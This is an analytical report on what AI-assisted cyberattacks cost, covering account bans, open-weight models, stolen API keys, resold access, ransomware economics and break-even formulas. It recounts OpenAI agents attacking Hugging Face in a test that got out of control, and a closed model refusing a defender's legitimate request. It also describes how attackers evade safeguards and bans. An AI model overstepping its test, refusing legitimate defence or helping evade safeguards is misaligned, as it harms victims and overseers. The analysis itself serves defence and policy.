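An attacker's effective price per token is the average token price plus the cost of setting up an account divided by the number of tokens the attacker uses before the provider closes it. Suppose an account costs $50 in false papers, payment details and working time (an invented figure), and tokens cost $0.40 per million, roughly the price of a long run on Claude Opus 5.5 with caching. If the provider closes the account after 10 million tokens, the effective price is $5.40 per million. If the provider closes it after a billion tokens, the effective price is $0.45 per million. A cut in token prices doesn't reduce the setup cost, so an attacker whose accounts are closed quickly gains little from it.

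### Ordinary accounts

Some attackers' accounts with AI services last a long time. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into networks and steal data for extortion. The operation may have affected 17 or more organisations in one month. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports several criminal operations that relied on Claude Code for weeks. Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026) describes a small group, or possibly one person, who broke into more than 600 firewalls in five weeks using commercial AI services. According to Moses, who writes for Amazon's security blog, this attacker used several such services, so a ban from one of them would probably not have ended the campaign.

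An agent that uses 100 million tokens every ten hours, about the pace of Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, uses 7 billion in a month. Spread over that many tokens, a $50 account adds less than a cent to the cost of each million. But these cases came to light because the accounts lasted long enough to do damage. An account that a provider closes within minutes leaves little to report, so the typical T may be much lower.

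### Open-weight models

Nobody can ban an attacker from using an open-weight model that is on the attacker's machine. The main drawback for attackers is that the best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of that gap in hacking ability. For each of two open-weight models, it looked for the closed model with the most similar results and compared the release dates.

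The short tests consisted of 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty, from technical non-expert to expert, with five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as February's Opus 4.6 at all four levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. The longer test, The Last Ones, consisted of ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this test as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and had not been a leading model for hacking.

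AISI concluded that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the most capable closed models. In unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

| Open-weight and closed model | Cost per short task | Cost of a 100-million-token range run |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | $6.12 and $15.17 | $46 and $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 | $0.28 and $12.50 | $1.19 and $85 |

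The costs per task cover only tasks that both models solved every time, so they leave out harder ones, where the cheaper model might need many attempts or never succeed. The range costs are for equal numbers of tokens, so they don't show what it would cost each model to make the same progress. AISI also used the developers' advertised prices for the open-weight models, although it ran them through other companies. The $1.19 figure is out of date, because at DeepSeek's prices in late 2026, 100 million tokens cost at least $2.20, which is the price if all of them are cached input outside peak hours.

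The capability gap is uncertain too. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of what it was doing in a long run. On the short tasks, the same pairs of models still matched when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks. These comparisons don't show whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

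The first evidence on that came within weeks, when AISI and CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack in one of ten runs. Opus 4.6 had averaged about 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22, so on this range K3 was roughly five months behind the leading models, which is within AISI's estimate.

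K3 was further behind at writing exploits. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores how far it gets towards taking control. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models gained full control through about 20 of the flaws, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that neither Chinese model gained full control through any of them. An attacker who relied on open weights in the summer of 2026 could therefore move through a weakly defended network but would have struggled to develop a new browser exploit.

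The American models in this comparison had their system-level safeguards switched off. These safeguards are separate programs that monitor a model's activity and block dangerous work. An attacker with an ordinary account gets the model with them on, so an open-weight model five months behind the best closed model may be more useful for some attacks.

Downloading a model costs nothing, but running it privately can cost more than using it at the developer's list price. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports running the model on cloud servers with Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips. If the model needs eight chips at $4.50 an hour each, about what an H100 cost in the Princeton experiment, a ten-hour run costs $360, compared with $46 at Z.ai's prices. If eight agents share the chips, the cost falls to $45 per agent. Private hosting suits a group that keeps many agents busy. A novice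 with one agent will usually do better to pay a hosting company by the token. The company may ban the novice, who can then take the same model to another host.

Attackers don't necessarily choose the most capable open-weight model. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes Artex, a free program for running hacking agents that works with both closed and open-weight models. Models from the DeepSeek Flash family were by far the most common on the attackers' installations that researchers analysed. The FBI attributes this to the models' ability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards.

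### Stolen accounts and keys

Software that uses a model identifies itself to the provider with an API key, a secret string of characters that works like a password and determines who is billed. An attacker who copies a company's key can run models at that company's expense until someone notices or the credit runs out, a practice security researchers call "LLMjacking".

Amazon's November 2026 report describes attackers who used stolen keys to carry out further thefts. They were running Artex, which began as a tool for companies to test their own security, according to *Pirater pour survivre* (Baba Aissa, 2026). Amazon operates a network of decoy servers called MadPot and had disguised some of them as model services. From 3 October to 5 November, Artex agents sent these decoys requests meant for a real model. Because an agent resends its history at every turn, Amazon received the operators'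 instructions and the agents' earlier commands and progress notes.

GameBusiness.jp's *AI攻撃エージェントの「作業メモ」をAmazonのハニーポットが捕捉* (2026) describes AI attack agents whose working notes were captured by an Amazon honeypot. Most of the activity aimed at stealing API keys, often from the servers through which companies send all their model requests. The attackers graded what they found as leads, keys that worked, or keys whose remaining credit they had confirmed. They loaded stolen keys into their own server and used the credit to run agents that looked for more keys. Amazon has moderate confidence that several groups linked to China were responsible. It found nothing new in their methods except speed and persistence.

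Such a campaign can grow without its operators spending any money if the average stolen key provides more credit than the agents use to find the next one. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents use $20 of tokens to find each key and that a key provides $60 of credit before its owner cancels it. Each key then provides enough credit to find three more. If the price of tokens halves, finding a key costs $10, and the same credit is enough to find six. Cheaper tokens therefore help even attackers who don't pay for them. A spending limit of $15 per key would stop this growth at the old price but not at the new one.

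Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* recommends such limits, along with keys that work only for certain models and alerts for sudden rises in spending. It also notes that the evidence comes from decoys rather than victims. Amazon's records show how the scheme worked, but they don't reliably show how much model access the attackers obtained.

Other decoys confirm that thieves want this kind of access. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes how a security researcher planted false Amazon cloud credentials on a small group of servers. Over six days, one operator stole 53 of them and tried each one on Amazon's cheapest text-generating model within ten seconds of stealing it, presumably to check that it worked. *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026) reports that attempts to attack AI systems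 on Amazon's decoy network rose by about 800% in six months. The figure doesn't show how many of these attempts would have worked against real systems.

Attackers can also use stolen cloud credentials to get hardware. Sysdig, a cloud security company, investigated an intruder who used a victim's Amazon account to run existing models and to rent chips for training one. Someone with this kind of access can run an open-weight model privately without paying for the machines, which are the main cost of doing so.

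Attackers also break into customers' accounts. In October 2026, they broke into accounts on OpenCode, an AI coding platform, and spent the users' money. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, reports that this affected 1.4% of users and that some lost as much as $1,700. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through Zero Energy cost $168, so $1,700 would pay for ten runs at that price if the attackers spent it on models.

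A stolen key gives the attacker the same model as the victim, with the same safeguards, and the key can stop working in the middle of an attack. Stealing the first key also takes skill and time, or agents that already have a model to run on.

### Resold access

Attackers who can't steal access to a model themselves can buy stolen access. Rankiteo's *AWS and Operation Bizarre Bazaar Victims* describes sellers on Telegram and Discord who offer it as discounted chatbot subscriptions. The paper links one operation to more than 35,000 attack sessions across over 30 model providers. Many buyers may just want a cheaper chatbot, so these figures don't measure demand from hackers.

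Rankiteo also states that a victim's bill can exceed $46,000 a day with Claude 2 models and $100,000 a day with Claude 3 Opus. Those models are long out of date, and the figures are for heavy use, not a typical theft. But $46,000 would pay for more than 270 of GPT-6.2 Astra's median runs through Zero Energy, so one day of heavy use on a large company's account could supply many attackers.

Resellers pay almost nothing for their tokens, so they can profit at almost any price. Buyers have to allow for access that stops working early. If a seller charges 30% of the list price and half of the access fails before the buyer can use it, the buyer effectively pays 60% of the list price. Buyers also have little recourse if a seller supplies a weaker model than promised, and the seller may be able to read everything they send and receive, so an organised group may prefer to steal its own keys. Novices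 and solo criminals have more to gain from buying resold access, since it spares them both the theft and the identity checks.

### What raises the price

Refusals make a successful attack more expensive because the attacker needs more attempts. If safeguards stop half of all attempts, the cost per success at most doubles, and a tenfold yearly fall in computing costs would cancel that increase in 3.6 months. If safeguards stop 99% of attempts, the cost per success can rise a hundredfold, and the same yearly fall would cancel that increase in two years. Safeguards therefore have to stop nearly all attempts to keep an attack expensive for long, unless refused requests also lead to a ban.

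The safeguards on the open-weight models had large gaps. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing exploits. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking a simulated network. In any case, people who download a model can remove its safeguards.

Account bans affect T in the formula above, and identity checks mainly affect A. Requiring proof of identity before a model will help with sensitive security work makes each new account harder to obtain. The Artex records show that the attackers also tried to pass a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check with faked live video, generated on a single consumer graphics card. The company that ran the check rejected every recorded attempt. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one company's system over about a month. A check at sign-up also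 doesn't stop a thief who copies the key of a customer who has already passed it.

Restricted release goes further, limiting a model to organisations the developer has chosen, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In CAISI's results, Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, while the publicly available GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored 41% and 38%. But on another set of hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and Mythos Preview 66%. Restricting a model delays access to its abilities only until a competitor sells something similar. It also gives thieves a reason to target the chosen organisations.

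A developer could also make a model worse at hacking by removing material on cyberattacks from its training data. In a hypothetical example, if this lowered the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks from 90% to 80% and each attempt cost the same, the average cost per success would rise by only an eighth. The increase could be larger for the few tasks that depend most on the missing material. This approach has an advantage over refusals for a model that anyone can download, because an attacker would have to teach the model the lost skill again.

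### The dispute over open weights

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that capable open-weight models could lead to widespread and devastating cyberattacks. He and others have suggested that governments may need to restrict the distribution and use of such models. According to AISI, open-weight models pose a different risk from closed ones because publishing the weights permanently removes the developer's ability to monitor use, improve the safeguards when someone finds a weakness, ban users or withdraw the model.

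Artex shows how hard it is to withdraw software once it has been released. Its developer removed it from GitHub, a site for sharing software, on 8 October 2026 after reports of abuse. The FBI notes that copies, adapted versions and a commercial edition continued to circulate, and that in early November researchers could still find more than 1,600 installations exposed to the internet.

Supporters of open-weight models argue that these models help defenders more than attackers. An organisation can run such a model without sending sensitive data to anyone else, adapt it to its own systems, and rely on it without worrying that a provider will change or withdraw it. AISI agrees that open weights have these benefits and adds that they make some kinds of safety research possible.

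The supporters' best example comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents running on closed models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test that got out of control. As Forlini recounts, Hugging Face first asked a closed model for help with its defence, but the model's safeguards made it refuse. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which helped it fend off the attack.

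That case shows the harm done by safeguards that don't distinguish defenders from attackers. It is weaker evidence that defenders need open weights, because a closed model would have worked as well if Hugging Face had already been approved to use it for security work. Firms would need that approval before an attack, since they can't wait days for an identity check during one. Small firms that have never thought about such an emergency are the least likely to have applied.

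The effect of a restriction also depends on what alternatives attackers have. The FBI's finding about DeepSeek Flash could support arguments for or against a restriction. Those models are open-weight, but DeepSeek also sells access by the token, and the models' low price and weak safeguards would attract attackers even if nobody could download them. A restriction on downloads alone would leave that service in place. Models that are already public would also stay in circulation, and a law in one country would not bind developers elsewhere.

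The argument for restricting access is strongest for models that can do something no public model can do yet, such as reliably writing browser exploits. Delaying attackers' access by even a few months gives defenders time to use the closed models to find and fix flaws. The delay helps much less if an organisation takes longer than that to install the fixes.

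## What attackers already spend and what criminal markets sell

Attackers managed without AI for decades, and other criminals already sell them much of what an AI agent could do. An agent changes who can attack only where it is cheaper or better than what attackers can buy or hire. The trade in criminal tools, access and labour is called crime-as-a-service. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the EU police agency's assessment of online crime, describes attackers working for states as one group of customers of this trade among others.

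### What is for sale

The simplest product is a rented denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it stops responding. Europol finds that these services are widely available but often have little impact, because targets usually have effective protection. AI adds little to these attacks because the customer is renting traffic.

A phishing kit contains fake login pages and messages for tricking people into giving up their passwords. Fraudsters already use generative AI to make such messages more personal and convincing, so AI probably improves phishing kits more than it lowers their price.

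Many stolen passwords come from infostealers, malicious programs that copy them from infected computers. In November 2025, police took down or disrupted more than 1,000 servers behind two such programs and a network of hijacked machines. The infrastructure included hundreds of thousands of infected computers holding millions of stolen credentials. Cloudflare's *Black Basta’s blunder* describes how initial access brokers search collections like these for accounts that open a company's remote-access system, then sell that access to ransomware gangs. Attackers can therefore use stolen passwords that already work instead of having an AI agent break into a network.

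Ransomware developers lease their software to affiliates, who carry out the attacks and share the ransom with them. The lease can include a negotiation service, a website for publishing stolen data and help with money laundering. Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025. Criminals can also rent servers from companies that ignore police requests and route their traffic through other people's home devices, and cheaper tokens don't lower the cost of either.

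The evidence on prices is uneven. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) traced payments using a database that a hacker stole from the ransomware group LockBit. Krebs on Security (2022), a news site, took its figures from the leaked chats of another ransomware group, Conti. Flare's *Supply Chain Ransomware* (2026) relies on criminals' forum posts. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) gives a general price range for zero-day exploits.

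| Product | Price | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to LockBit's beginner programme, 2025 | $777 | Bitcoin payments |
| Access to LockBit 5.0, released September 2025 | About $500 | Europol's report |
| Use of Qilin, a leading ransomware service | 15% to 20% of each ransom | Terms offered to affiliates |
| DragonForce's analysis of stolen data | Can exceed 20% of the ransom | Terms offered to affiliates |
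| Licence for Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing networks | $60,000, half of it for a middleman | Conti's internal chats |
| About 4,000 private collections of GitHub's code | $50,000, then $95,000 | Asking prices |
| Zero-day exploit for a web browser | A few hundred thousand to several million dollars | General market estimate |

TeamPCP stole the GitHub code in May 2026 and offered it for $50,000 or more. Within two days it had passed the data to another group, LAPSUS$, which asked for $95,000. Flare says TeamPCP did this because it is good at breaking in, while LAPSUS$ has a leak site and contacts with buyers. Asking prices don't prove a sale, but if anyone paid the higher price, those contacts were worth up to $45,000. An AI agent that only breaks into networks doesn't supply contacts with buyers.

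Buyers also risk being cheated by sellers. Europol describes "exit scams" as endemic. In these scams, a marketplace's administrators suddenly shut it down and disappear with the users' money. Fraud probably raises the average price novices pay above the advertised one, because they have the least experience telling honest sellers from frauds.

### Criminal AI services

Some criminal AI services resell ordinary models, as with the stolen chatbot subscriptions sold on Telegram and Discord. Rebranding a model doesn't make it better at hacking, and these services compete with cheap open-weight models. At DeepSeek's off-peak price, $100 buys about 4.5 billion cached input tokens of V4-Pro. A criminal service is worth much more than an open-weight model costs only if it adds something, such as an account that lasts, good software around the model, or a model without safeguards.

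Services that sell finished work can charge more. In August 2025, the ransomware group DragonForce began offering to analyse the data its affiliates had stolen and to write call scripts and letters for pressuring the victim. A 20% fee on a $1 million ransom would be $200,000. Most of this work is reading and writing, which language models do cheaply. Reading 100,000 pages of 500 words each (about 67 million tokens) once would cost about $7 with GPT-6 Luna or $270 with Claude Opus 5.5.

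The information in such files affects how much criminals can demand. Castaño and colleagues found that LockBit's affiliates cited victims' insurance contracts and bank statements during negotiations. A cheap model could help a solo criminal find these documents without paying a specialist. But the model could miss the important ones, and the criminal would still have to persuade the victim to pay.

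### Cheap ransomware and few victims

LockBit's database is useful because it includes beginners as well as successful criminals. The group had lost almost 80% of its revenue after police seized its systems in 2024, and it used the $777 programme to find new affiliates. The database covers December 2024 to April 2025 and lists 75 users, 62 of whom the group labelled "newbie". LockBit generated 2,338 Bitcoin addresses for entry fees, but only 12 ever received money. Some recruits may have paid in Monero, a cryptocurrency that is harder to trace.

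The database contains 208 negotiation chats, though in many of them the victim never replied. Castaño and colleagues found 19 addresses in the chats that had received money. They received 6.77 bitcoins in total, worth about $700,000 at late May 2025 prices, or $37,000 per address. The true total may be higher, because victims could also pay in Monero. The database also lists nearly 60,000 addresses for the group's own share of ransoms, but only 19 of those had received money, so counting addresses would greatly overstate the number of paying victims.

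The group usually kept 19% to 20% of a payment, so an affiliate would keep about $30,000 of an average payment. The $777 entry fee is less than 3% of that. Halving the fee would make little difference to someone who can break into a company, and it wouldn't help anyone else earn money.

A bigger giveaway had even weaker results. In March 2026, the ransomware group Vect announced that every member of BreachForums, a criminal forum with about 300,000 members, would receive a key to its software. By 28 April, Vect's leak site listed only two victims, though other sources reported 25. A month is a short time, and leak sites often leave out victims who pay. Vect's software also permanently destroyed all but the smallest files, so victims had less reason to pay. Even so, 25 victims would be very few for 300,000 possible affiliates, most of whom probably lacked something other than ransomware.

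AI tools can help criminals put together their own ransomware, but this saves them only a few hundred dollars when a working version costs $500. An agent that can break into a company and spread through its network could matter a great deal to LockBit's beginners, because the $777 entry fee didn't include that ability.

### The Conti payroll

A Ukrainian security researcher leaked almost two years of Conti's internal chats in February 2022. Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023), in *Money Over Morals*, read more than 168,000 messages and traced the Bitcoin addresses in them. In one message, a manager called "mango" told the group's leader what his teams cost each month. The last column shows average pay per person.

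| Team | People | Monthly pay | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | $1,874 |
| Reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works) | 16 | $23,347 | $1,459 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 | $2,083 |
| Intelligence from public sources | 4 | $9,000 | $2,250 |
| New team, one member yet to start | 3 | $4,000 | $1,333 |
| Total | 81 | $146,294 | $1,806 |

Pay of $1,806 a month is about $11 an hour for 160 hours of work. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through Zero Energy, AISI's hardest test network, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, which is also about $11 an hour. Replacing Conti's ordinary programmers and testers with agents therefore wouldn't have cut its hourly labour cost much, though an agent may get far more done in an hour.

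Agents could also have saved Conti money by reducing its staff. A smaller staff would have needed less recruiting and management, and fewer people could have betrayed the group. Conti's personnel department spent thousands of dollars a month on access to job sites, and some recruits didn't know they were working for criminals. Managers had to organise the work, approve expenses and watch for disloyalty. In August 2021, a disgruntled affiliate published the group's training materials.

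Mango's list covers only part of Conti. Across the leaked addresses, Gray and colleagues found $31.2 million in salaries and reimbursed expenses, and $77.9 million in confirmed or likely ransom payments to the group. The income figure is incomplete, since the cryptocurrency analysis firm Chainalysis estimated Conti's revenue at $180 million or more in 2021 alone. Spread evenly over the 20 months of chats, salaries and expenses come to about $19 million a year, roughly a tenth of $180 million. Affiliates received part of the revenue, so salaries and expenses were a larger share of the core group's own income.

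### The affiliates' share

Breaking in is the most expensive labour in ransomware, and affiliates do it for a share of the ransom. Gray and colleagues examined 32 confirmed Conti payment addresses and found that 17 had split the money between two wallets in exact percentages. The core group's share ranged from 5% to 40% and was most often 20%. If the core group took 20% of a $1 million ransom, the affiliate would receive $800,000, enough to pay all 81 people on mango's list for more than five months.

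An agent that could do an affiliate's work would therefore reduce a much larger cost than the payroll. If the core group kept the whole ransom instead of 20%, its income per attack would rise fivefold. It would lose some of that gain by taking on the affiliates' other burdens, which include paying for stolen access, negotiating with victims and risking arrest. Affiliates, who already receive most of the ransom, could also benefit, because cheap agents would let them attack more companies in the same time.

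According to Krebs on Security, Conti had access to tens of thousands of hacked computers on an average day and paid for services that helped it pick out those inside large companies. One more hacked computer was therefore worth little to it. Skilled people to sort the computers and follow up the promising ones were probably scarcer, and AI agents can do some of that work.

### Black Basta and the bias in leaks

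Many members of Black Basta, a later ransomware group, had worked for Conti, according to the threat-intelligence company Analyst1 (2025). About 200,000 Black Basta messages, sent between September 2023 and September 2024, became public in February 2025. *Behind Black Basta* (Yoshikawa, Kasuya et al., 2025) describes defined roles, a strict hierarchy and an office where members worked, ate and slept. The group has reportedly extorted more than $100 million. Flare's *Black Basta* (2025) identified 50 aliases in the chats and found that the leader and a few others sent most of the messages. In April 2024, the leader wrote that he had squeezed his people dry that week. A group this small and overworked could gain more from having AI agents do some of its work than from spending less on software.

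The group already got many of its exploits for free. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Leaked ransomware chat logs offer unique insights into attack methodologies*, it mostly used known flaws for which someone had published demonstration code. Agents that write an exploit for $3 would have saved it little on those flaws. They could have helped more with flaws that had no public code, or had none yet. Yoshikawa and colleagues found members discussing how to exploit new flaws within days of their disclosure.

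Leaks give a distorted picture of the average criminal. Conti and Black Basta were successful enough to make people want to expose them, while groups that fail after a month rarely leave payroll records for researchers to study. The leaker may also have a grudge. Nobody knows who released Black Basta's chats, but a researcher quoted by Communications of the ACM thinks the vengeful tone suggests the leaker had inside access.

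Analysts who read the same messages disagree about how well the group worked. SecurityWeek contrasts three analyses that depict a professional business with one by the security company Prodaft, which describes a gang struggling with internal conflicts. The two views are compatible, but if conflicts between members were what held the group back, replacing some of them with AI agents would help it by more than the salaries saved.

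### Zero-days at the top of the market

Exploits for unknown flaws ("zero-days") in web browsers cost from a few hundred thousand to several million dollars, according to Wired-Gov. It also cites older RAND research that found zero-day exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery. A buyer who paid $1 million and could use the exploit for that long would spend about $145,000 a year. That is far too much for a novice, but it could make sense for an agency with many important targets. However, a single careless use could reveal the flaw and end the exploit's value.

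A few criminal groups use zero-days too. According to Europol, Cl0p is known for exploiting zero-days systematically. Its members develop their own malware and sometimes their own exploits. Black Basta looked at zero-days that others were selling. But passwords and known flaws work well enough for most ransomware groups and cost much less.

AI could reduce the cost of finding zero-days, but the effect on their prices is hard to predict. Claude Mythos Preview reportedly helped find 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. If attackers can also find flaws cheaply with AI, the supply of exploits will grow and prices may fall. But defenders can use the same models to fix flaws sooner, which shortens the useful life of exploits and makes working ones scarcer.

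The purchase price of an exploit is a less useful guide to what an attack costs a state. RAND cites an estimate that buying or developing an exploit for the Chrome browser costs $500,000. A state that already has a team, infrastructure and a stock of exploits pays much less than that for one more attack, because it can reuse the same capability.

### Five levels of budget and skill

RAND's scale of attackers, from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), sets a maximum budget for each of its five operational capacity (OC) levels.

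| Level | Maximum budget | Staff and time | Closest kind of attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | $1,000 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Novices |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | $10,000 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Solo criminals |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | $1 million | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Organised criminal groups |
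| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | $10 million | 100 people with varied expertise, one year | Leading cyber powers; states with small programmes fall between OC3 and OC4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations | $1 billion | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Leading cyber powers |

The budgets exclude resources that attackers already have and that an AI agent does not give a novice. An OC2 attacker starts with personal infrastructure and an OC3 group with much more, while attackers at the top two levels can use state resources such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications.

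If they could get GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, a novice with $1,000 could pay for about six of its median runs through Zero Energy, and a solo criminal with $10,000 could pay for about 60. Computing costs alone no longer prevent a novice from carrying out this kind of intrusion. Such sums are trivial for the leading powers. RAND thinks the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020.

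RAND also asked experts to rate how likely each level of attacker was to succeed at 38 kinds of attack, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). For most of the attacks, the imagined victim was an average technology company with ordinary security.

| Task | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known flaws in software that the victim hasn't updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
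| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Extending access once inside | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Using zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribing or recruiting insiders | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

These scores are rough averages of expert opinion from before the recent progress in agents, so they show what attackers could do with little help from AI. The OC3 scores are for the most capable attacker at that level, which can exaggerate the gap between a typical criminal group and a novice.

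The gap between novices and organised groups is only one point for known flaws, so a better tool can't add much. It is three points for extending access and for individual zero-days. Agents have made great progress on both, so novices and solo criminals could gain most there. The gap for bribery is also three points, but cheaper tokens do little to close it because the attacker still needs money for the bribe and an employee willing to take it.

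## When cheaper computing makes an attack worth carrying out

An attack pays on average when the expected profit per target, q × V − P × N − F, is above zero. Rearranging this gives the break-even condition, which states how much a successful attack must bring in:

V > (P × N + F) / q

The right-hand side is the cost per success, including computing and all other costs. The criminal in the earlier example uses 10 million tokens on each small firm, succeeds against one in fifty and has other costs of $10 per firm.

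| Price per million tokens | Computing per firm | Break-even value of a success |
|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $40.00 | $2,500 |
| $0.40 | $4.00 | $700 |
| $0.04 | $0.40 | $520 |
| Free | $0 | $500 |

The first tenfold price cut makes it worth attacking firms that would yield between $700 and $2,500. A second tenfold cut adds only firms that would yield between $520 and $700. No price cut makes it worth attacking firms that would yield less than $500, because the other costs alone come to $500 (F / q).

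Cheaper computing therefore makes targets of modest value worth attacking, since large companies have long been worth attacking. Surnow's *Who Pays?* lists ransoms of $4.4 million from Colonial Pipeline in 2021, $15 million from the casino operator Caesars in 2023 and $19 million from the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges in 2026. A one-in-a-thousand chance of $15 million is worth $15,000, about 90 times the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through Zero Energy. Surnow expects small and foreign firms to suffer the heaviest losses from AI-powered attacks, mainly because they have weaker defences and less access to the best models. Weak defences raise q, which lowers the break-even value just as cheaper tokens do.

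A price cut can also change how many tokens an attacker uses. In AISI's illustration, success rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or about 18 percentage points per tenfold increase. If b is that rate written as a fraction (0.18) and N is the number of tokens used so far, one more token adds about b / (N × ln 10) to the chance of success. An attacker maximizing profit would stop when that gain, multiplied by the value of a successful attack (V), equals the price of a token. The most profitable amount to spend is then b × V / ln 10, or about 8% of V, regardless of the token price.

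An attacker who spends $15.50 on a target worth $200 can buy 3.9 million tokens at $4 per million, for an expected gain of $5 before other costs. If the price falls to $0.40 per million, buying the same number of tokens raises the expected gain to $19, while spending the same $15.50 on ten times as many raises it to $41. More than half of the $36 improvement therefore comes from using more tokens in the attack.

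### Little-used software and tailored extortion

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a similar equation for an attack that exploits one flaw against many victims:

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding and exploiting the flaw

The cost of an exploit doesn't depend much on how many people use the software. A program with 10,000 users is easier to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier. Criminals have therefore concentrated on popular software and treated every victim alike, for example by locking all their files. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models change both habits, because they can find easy flaws in programs that no human attacker would bother to study and work out what each victim would pay most to protect.

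To test the first idea, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet search 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported 54 flaws, of which 19 were real and three were severe. The search cost $270, or $90 per severe flaw, which the team considered too expensive for criminals at the time.

The model could not produce working exploits, so the researchers checked all 54 reports by hand, which probably cost more than the search. If each check took 20 minutes at $125 an hour, the checks added $750 per severe flaw. If the software had at most 1,000 users, an attacker would have to earn at least 84 cents from each to break even, compared with 9 cents if checking were free. Agents that test their own exploits, as Quantro's did in 2026, remove much of that work, so they may do more than lower token prices to make attacks on little-used software worth carrying out.

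Tailored extortion can make an attack worth carrying out by raising the profit per victim. The team searched half a million emails from employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional search tool found just over 300 passwords for $1.50. Language models found twice as many, with fewer false alarms, for $60 to $100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each of 150 employees' emails and correctly worked out that one was having an affair with a colleague. Running it over the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

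That was a poor investment in 2025. If the job cost $3,000 then and prices have since fallen by a factor of 3 to 13 each year, it now costs about $50 to $530, or $0.35 to $3.50 per employee. A criminal who already has the emails might well pay that. But the search found one affair among 150 people, and a blackmail victim may go to the police or refuse to pay.

### Why most possible attacks don't pay

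Most people who neglect their security come to no harm. Florêncio and Herley (2011) explain this in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* by comparing the attacker's costs and income. Someone who attacks a whole population can't tell in advance who is careless, so they also spend money on attempts that fail. The attack is profitable only if the average income per target exceeds the average cost, and an occasional easy victim isn't enough to ensure that.

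They give the example of people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1% of customers do this, and a script can find the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. The script then opens one account per million customers. If that account holds $100, the attack earns a hundredth of a cent per customer. If a hundred criminals try the same attack, they all get into the same account and share the $100.

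AI agents could change this result, though more through their ability than their price. Suppose an agent can research a customer for 3 cents, or a million customers for $30,000. Token prices would have to fall 300-fold for one $100 account to cover that cost. But if the agent could find 30% of the dogs' names and 30% of the usernames, it would open 900 accounts holding $90,000, and the attack would pay at the original price. It would still lose money if a hundred criminals competed for the same money or if the bank stopped most of the transfers. Florêncio and Herley count both among the main reasons attacks don't pay. Cheaper tokens probably increase the competition, since more criminals can afford to try.

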